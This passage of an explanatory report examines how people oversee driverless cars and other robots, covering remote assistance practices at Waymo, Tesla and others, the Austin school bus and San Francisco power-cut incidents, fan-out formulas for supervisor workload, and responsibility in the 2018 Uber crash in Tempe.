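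The agents therefore mostly answer the questions that are hardest for the software. These are leftover tasks of the kind Bainbridge described. Rewinding the video helps an agent catch up on a scene they have not been watching, but it takes time.

Some companies have the vehicle propose a plan for a person to approve. Motional's cars stop, describe the situation and suggest what to do next. The remote agent approves the plan or offers another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the car waits for approval. Agents who often approve plans can start doing so without thinking. Asking them an open question instead forces them to look at the scene, but gives less help to an agent who doesn't know the car's plan.

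### Why delay matters more for driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff can drive a vehicle remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls remote driving a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Some tools fall between advice and driving. Tesla's staff can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road and fully onto the shoulder by making it creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that the company's remote assistants are human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.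 His argument is reasonable when an agent's answer decides whether a stopped car moves. But the agent still can't brake, and a slow connection can do more harm when staff control a car than when they only advise it.

Latency is the delay on the connection between a vehicle and its remote operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph.

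A remote driver faces two delays, one while the picture arrives and another while the command goes back. If each takes 150 milliseconds, the car keeps travelling for 300 milliseconds, plus the driver's reaction time, before it responds to anything the driver sees. The delay also makes steering harder. A driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right, sees no effect yet, and may turn it further. By the time the picture catches up, the car is heading too far right. A remote driver can move and wait, as the lunar operators did, in a driveway but not in traffic.

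When remote staff only advise a vehicle, it can brake for a cyclist without waiting for them. It has also often stopped by the time it requests help. Their answer is usually still correct after a connection delay of a third of a second, because obstacles such as cones closing a lane will still be there.

A remote agent's time to look and think is much longer than the connection delay. If an agent takes five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 metres before the answer is ready, while an extra 100 milliseconds on the connection adds only 15 centimetres. Even with a perfect connection, the vehicle therefore has to check that the advice still fits the scene. This check works well when a pedestrian has walked into the proposed path, because the sensors can detect one, but less well when the advice concerns something the vehicle's software cannot decide.

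### The school bus in Austin

Such a case occurred in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this.

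An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed.

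Six vehicles passed the bus, one Waymo and five others. There was no crash. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

The car was right to stop, and it drove on only after a person wrongly answered "No" to its question about the bus. Waymo says its cars can reject suggestions. This car could have rejected a path that led into a child on the road, since its sensors should detect the child. But it had asked about the bus because it was unsure. To reject the "No", it would have needed to be confident that the bus's signals were on, and then it would have had less reason to ask.

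The question was also ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the agent meant. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "no". The agent may have had a poor view, looked too quickly or chosen the wrong reply by mistake, or may have seen other vehicles passing and concluded that the bus wasn't loading.

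If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits unnecessarily and holds up traffic, but a wrong "No" may lead it to drive into the path of a child. A company could therefore let a single "Yes" keep the car waiting, but require a second agent to confirm a "No" whenever the software suspects a school bus. The second agent would have to look at the video without seeing the first answer, or the check would add little.

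### A recall that did not settle the matter

Waymo had already recalled its software a month earlier over how its cars behaved around school buses. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had started looking into a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. NHTSA said the car passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off.

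NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. It traces the behaviour to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

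The recall filing doesn't mention remote staff. In the Austin incident, about two months after the update, the car moved after a person's answer. Correcting the software's reasoning about blocked buses wouldn't necessarily prevent that, because the car can pass a bus for more than one reason.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

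That reply is some evidence of improvement, but the eight months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. In Atlanta, reports depended on someone spotting a violation as it happened. A lack of citations is therefore stronger evidence of improvement in Austin than in a city whose buses have no cameras.

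Koopman also reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Both figures could be right, since passing a school bus rarely ends in a crash, and a good overall record can hide a fault that appears in only one kind of situation.

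### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published its findings on 31 March, based on the letters and follow-up correspondence. The table gives the main answers. "US" under licence means remote staff must hold an American driving licence.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Licence | One-way latency | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
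|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except a few people whose disability prevents them from getting one | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, for at least three years | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
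| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine licence for staff there | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | US | At worst 333 ms | No |

All seven companies withheld how often their staff intervene. Markey's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo considers it a trade secret and says a raw count of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve most of them without an answer from staff. May Mobility says companies count sessions differently, so their numbers would not be comparable.

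These are reasonable objections to publishing only the number of requests. A company could instead publish how many answers changed what a vehicle did, and how many of those were wrong. If agents are right 99.9% of the time, a company whose agents give 10,000 such answers a week would have about ten wrong ones a week, while a company with 100 would have about one every ten weeks. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the Austin mistake was rare.

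Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office objects that these agents may not know American road rules. Waymo says it trains them on local rules and gives the most complex tasks to an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States. A licence test checks what a person knows, but it is a weak check on whether they can read a traffic scene from camera images.

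The office links the Austin incident to these concerns by asking whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated images. But the agent was in Michigan, so the case isn't evidence of harm from overseas staffing. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence, and someone working in Michigan probably had an American one. Ordinary latency also seems an unlikely cause. The car had stopped for the bus before it contacted the agent, and the stop arms were still out when it left, so an image a fraction of a second old should have shown the same thing.

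Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says the network route matters more than the mileage, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's latency is two-thirds, or 100 milliseconds, higher overseas than in the US. That difference would be a concern for remote driving, but it is small compared with the seconds an agent spends on an answer. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The companies also may not all measure latency in the same way.

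Six companies' letters say in some form that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, although the office attributed this claim to every company. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely, Nuro's software overrides risky instructions, and Zoox says its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality". May Mobility and Motional both say the vehicle checks conditions before it carries out a suggestion. Tesla's letter describes limits on remote commands, such as checks of the connection and the car's condition, but does not say outright that the car rejects bad advice. The Austin incident shows that such a safeguard can fail at Waymo, and the other companies provided no test results to show that theirs work better.

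The letters also describe shifts and breaks, which the office's findings cover less. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Research on vigilance favours frequent breaks, but it mostly tested people watching for rare signals, whereas remote assistants answer separate requests.

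Waymo judges its agents by speed as well as accuracy, and Motional measures how long its agents take to resolve a request. A fast answer gets a car out of the way, but pressure for speed may discourage an agent from rewinding the video or asking a supervisor. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. This stops the agent from repeating the error on live requests, but could make agents reluctant to report errors that nobody else has noticed.

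After publishing the findings, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and announced that he was preparing legislation on it.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Markey also asked the companies about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its letter of 26 March 2026, though two such crashes had already happened. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its crash reports confidential, including the descriptions of what happened. Electrek (2026) reports that it released all 17 descriptions in May. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to withhold theirs.

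The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. The car wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car, asked for help. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reports one injury, which did not require a hospital stay. In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, neither car had passengers.

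In May 2026, a remotely driven Tesla in Houston hit a tree stump. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* reports minor damage and no injuries. Tesla had never before listed a remote operator as the driver on the federal crash form, so a search of that entry alone would have missed the two earlier remotely driven crashes.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes two more crashes that followed in August. In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The remote driver moved the car forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remote driver steering between a utility pole and a rubbish container in an alley hit the container at about 1 mph.

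In all five crashes, the car hit something that wasn't moving. Latency may have contributed to the faster ones. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.2 metres at 9 mph, enough to turn a near miss into a collision, but only about five centimetres at 0.4 mph. In Dallas, the remote driver probably had trouble judging the gap on a screen, which a faster connection wouldn't fix. Cameras that show the corners of the car, or software that stops it before contact, might help more.

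The speed limit appears to have kept the damage small, but it didn't prevent the crashes, and having a safety monitor present didn't prevent the first two. A monitor who has just handed the problem to a remote driver may assume that the driver can see the fence, and hesitate to intervene.

Five crashes don't show that remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the car to drive itself. Remote drivers take over when a car is already stuck or confused, often in a tight space, where any driver would be more likely to scrape something. Tesla also doesn't disclose how often its remote staff take control, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rate.

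Tesla argues that remote driving at low speed can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or emergency crew to arrive. If the car is blocking an ambulance, the risk of a scraped bumper may be acceptable. Companies that let remote staff give only advice can wait a long time for someone to reach a vehicle that can't find a safe way out.

This choice matters more when nobody can drive the vehicle by hand. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If the software fails in an ordinary car, a safety monitor or mechanic can get into the driver's seat. A stuck Cybercab depends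 much more on its own software, a remote driver or a recovery crew.

### Passengers and emergency crews

A passenger may be the first person to notice that something is wrong. ABC15 describes an Arizona man who phoned Waymo's rider support from the back seat when traffic cones kept his car from completing a right turn. Riders can also press a support button on the car's screen or call through the app, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*.

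Companies differ in how much their remote staff can learn about the passenger. Tesla's remote operators can talk to riders through the car's audio system. Motional's can see outside the vehicle but have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin. This protects the passenger's privacy, but a remote assistant who can guide the car around a roadblock may not know that the passenger is ill.

A sleeping passenger presents a similar problem because remote staff can't shake someone who doesn't respond to a voice, as a taxi driver could, and may be unable to distinguish sleep from an overdose or a stroke on camera. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who was riding home late. He remembered soft music playing, and then firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

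Calling an ambulance is a sensible response to that uncertainty, because a missed emergency could be fatal. But most people asleep in a taxi late at night are probably just tired, and each needless call occupies a crew that someone else may need. Sounding a louder alarm in the cabin or calling the passenger's phone first would wake some of them. A robotaxi company could also send an employee to check, but that would take too long if the passenger had stopped breathing.

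After a collision, remote staff can call for help and direct the car. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped almost immediately. The girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi phoned emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived.

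The agent had no part in the collision, which happened far too quickly for the car to request help and get an answer. Waymo says in its letter that its remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions. Moving the car afterwards requires care because someone may be under it or close to it. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian as it pulled over. An agent who looks at the scene before the car moves could prevent that, if the cameras show where the person is and the car waits for the agent's answer.

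Police officers and firefighters also need someone to talk to when a driverless car is in their way, because it has no driver they can tell to back up and it may not understand their gestures. At Waymo, the Event Response Team speaks to police and passengers after an incident and arranges towing. Motional's agents can direct a car to move or stop at an emergency scene, and the company can send field staff if this doesn't work. These arrangements depend on a qualified person being free to respond, which is harder to guarantee when many cars need help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

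## How many robots can one person oversee?

One remote agent can help many cars if few of them need help at the same moment. Researchers call the number of robots one person can oversee at once "fan-out". It matters commercially because driverless taxis save little on wages if each one needs its own remote worker.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long one intervention takes.

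Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot works for 10 minutes before it needs 30 seconds of help. During those 10 minutes, the person can help 20 other robots for 30 seconds each. Including the first robot, the fan-out is 21.

With 21 robots, the person in the example would be busy for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the person could oversee at most 14 robots.

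Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 41. But a designer can also lengthen the neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help if the robot needs to get somewhere quickly.

The person spends most of the interaction time thinking. They have to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, decide what it should do and turn that decision into a command. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. Software can choose the next robot, but a person who doesn't know why it chose that one may take longer to understand the problem. Software that always picks the robot making the least progress may also keep sending the person to one with a broken wheel.

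Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This plateau doesn't always mean the person is overloaded, since a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets to reach.

### Robots that wait for attention

The formula assumes that a person responds as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell corrected it by adding the time a robot spends waiting:

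Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the person is helping another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Once the person turns to it, they need time to regain awareness of its situation, which the formula counts as interaction time. If the robots in the earlier example wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 21 to 11, and if they wait two minutes, it drops to 5. Waits also get longer as a fleet grows, so a company can't rely on a figure it measured with fewer robots.

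To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. None had operated drones professionally, though nine had some experience as pilots. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice a problem. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator wasn't working on anything else, so a heavy workload doesn't directly explain the longer delays. Better alerts might have shortened them more than extra staff would have.

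Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the computer support people had. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones needing help at that moment, and they could no longer control four drones effectively.

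Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the wait times in seconds don't apply to real drones. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did on their own.

A robotaxi that requests help doesn't have to wait for its overseer to notice the problem, but a robot that doesn't detect its own mistake, like the one in the third tunnel, never joins the queue for help.

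### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The 70 include its Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 may be free for routine questions. The ratio may have changed since then. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

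If each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out formula implies that this ratio requires each car to drive for an average of at least 21 minutes between requests. If agents are to be busy no more than 70% of the time, the average must be about 30 minutes.

Any qualified agent can take the next request, so the cars share one queue and wait much less. The table uses a standard queueing model in which cars need help at random times, independently of one another, and handling times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

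| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with 70 agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | Almost none |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |

With 70 agents, one is nearly always about to finish helping a car, so waits are short and a high ratio of cars to agents can work very well on an ordinary day. The waits stay short only if the cars need help independently of one another.

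If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour. Suppose requests jump to 12,000 an hour, or four per vehicle. After an hour, 3,600 requests are unanswered, and a new request has to wait about 26 minutes while the agents clear them.

This is a simplification, because not every vehicle is in service at once and a waiting car may not send another request. If each car can have only one request open, the backlog can't exceed 3,000 requests, one for each vehicle in the fleet, and the longest wait is about 21 minutes.

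Keeping up with 12,000 requests an hour would take 100 agents, and the extra 30 would have little to do on most days. Reacting early costs less than employing them. If the company notices the surge after ten minutes and brings requests back below capacity, the backlog reaches only 600 requests and the wait is about four minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for an answer before going. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog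 that left some cars standing in traffic.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

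Waymo says that requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) show what happened on the streets through city records and the mayor's text messages.

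- **2:20 pm:** Firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- **5:14 pm:** The city dispatched an ambulance, and a stationary Waymo car blocked its route. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 pm:** Firefighters were sent to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocked one of the crews.
- **5:46 pm:** Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine.
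- **5:53 pm:** A dispatcher who had called Waymo about the same car was still on hold.
- **6 to 8 pm:** The city received the largest number of reports about driverless cars, although Waymo had already suspended its service.

Suspending the service prevented new trips, but it didn't free the cars already stuck. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had overloaded the hotline as well as the queue for remote assistance.

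Waymo also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights before 5 pm. According to the city's records, dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm, which suggests that problems of some kind began earlier.

The backlog of requests probably wasn't the only cause. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request could have answered them in about six minutes. But the agents may have needed longer for each request, and they also had to help cars in other cities. A car that got through one dark junction might have had to ask again at the next.

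Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing. If it happened, extra agents couldn't have helped those cars until the connection returned.

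Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who co-wrote the drone study, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate because the software controlled when the cars requested help, and the company chose how many people were available to respond.

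Staffing based on average demand fails in an event like this because one cause makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Sharing requests among 70 agents evens out unrelated problems but helps little when every car in a district has the same one. The same cause can also disable the backup. The power cut affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had started calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm, and congested streets would have slowed any crew sent to fetch a stranded car.

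### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two changes that directly address the backlog. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Waymo can also tell its cars that an area has a power cut, so they request fewer confirmations.

Reducing requests probably helps more than adding a few agents, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced for safety. The mark also applies to many cars, so if it is wrong or out of date, all of them may become less cautious at once.

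At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. KQED reports that they also gave no number for the additional staff. Without these figures, the city can't tell how long the queue would be next time.

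Marking areas without power does not address the dead batteries and flooded roads that caused later stoppages. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The mayor then asked the state for rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

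SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans, update them as their fleets grow, and test them in exercises with city agencies. A useful exercise would simulate a request from every car in a city at once, with part of the mobile network down, and measure how long the last car waits.

### Drones and ships

The risk from a long wait depends on what the robot can do in the meantime. A car can usually stop, even if it blocks the road, but a drone in the air keeps using its battery. If a storm reaches 20 drones that share one operator, and each needs 30 seconds of attention, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. Each drone therefore needs a way to land safely without a response from the operator.

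Ships move more slowly, but their need for help varies over a voyage. Suppose each intervention takes ten minutes for staff at a shore control centre, an office that oversees ships with few or no crew. If a ship on the open sea can go two hours between interventions, the fan-out is 13 ships per person. If it can go only 20 minutes in a busy strait, the fan-out falls to 3. A centre that assigns 13 ships to each person must stagger their arrivals at the strait or bring in more staff before the ships get there. Fog could still slow several ships and make them all need attention at once.

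## Who is blamed when a supervised robot causes harm?

An overseer who fails to prevent an accident is the easiest person to blame, because stopping the robot was their job. But other people designed the robot, decided how many staff would watch it, and chose what those staff could see and do. Blame is hardest to assign when the overseer could have stopped the robot in principle but was unlikely to in practice.

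Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a harm. The person must have caused the harm or contributed to it, and must have understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls these the causal and the epistemic condition. For the overseer of a delivery drone, the epistemic condition means understanding why the drone crashed and how someone could have prevented it.

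Failing to act can count as contributing to the harm if acting was the person's job. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is reasonable. For example, a driver who shuts his eyes is to blame for not knowing that a child is in the road.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, was in the driver's seat and was the only person in the car.

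NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay where it was | Still looking down |
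| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision with a bicycle, and held back emergency braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
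| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

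The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun. If the software still couldn't avoid a collision after the delay within its braking limit of 7 m/s², it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Braking at that limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, if braking could have reached the limit instantly. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

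The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when a British test centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

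Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later disputed what she had been looking at. They said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. That would make Uber's own procedures part of the distraction, though she would still have been looking away from the road.

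Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much farther than the video shows. In a police visibility test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. An ordinary driver probably wouldn't see as far, because the officer was driving slowly and taking part in a test.

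Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then made note-taking easier with a tablet and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

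The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB makes these findings to prevent further crashes. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

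### Did anyone fall into a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On the usual view, people can answer for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour and explain it in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the responsibility. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned from data and experience, and if neither its maker nor its operator can predict that behaviour, neither meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover all the harm they do.

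One reply is that responsibility doesn't require such detailed foresight. The owner of an aggressive dog can't say which visitor it will bite, but is still to blame for leaving the gate open. Similarly, designers choose what to test, employers choose how to staff the work, and operators agree to do the job. Sven Nyholm makes a related argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that self-driving cars and military robots work in partnership with people who supervise them, set their goals and can change or stop them, so those people should be held responsible.

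In Tempe, several people and organisations seem to meet both conditions at least partly.

| | Contribution to the crash | What they knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Did not watch the road or brake | The car was experimental, and Uber banned phone use |
| Uber's engineers | Delayed emergency braking, switched off Volvo's system, and made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks | Operators routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it |
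| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and rarely checked recordings | Some operators were using their phones |
| Arizona's government | Allowed testing without reviewing how companies would manage the risk | The technology was still under development |
| Herzberg | Crossed in front of an approaching car | Signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, though drugs may have impaired her judgement |

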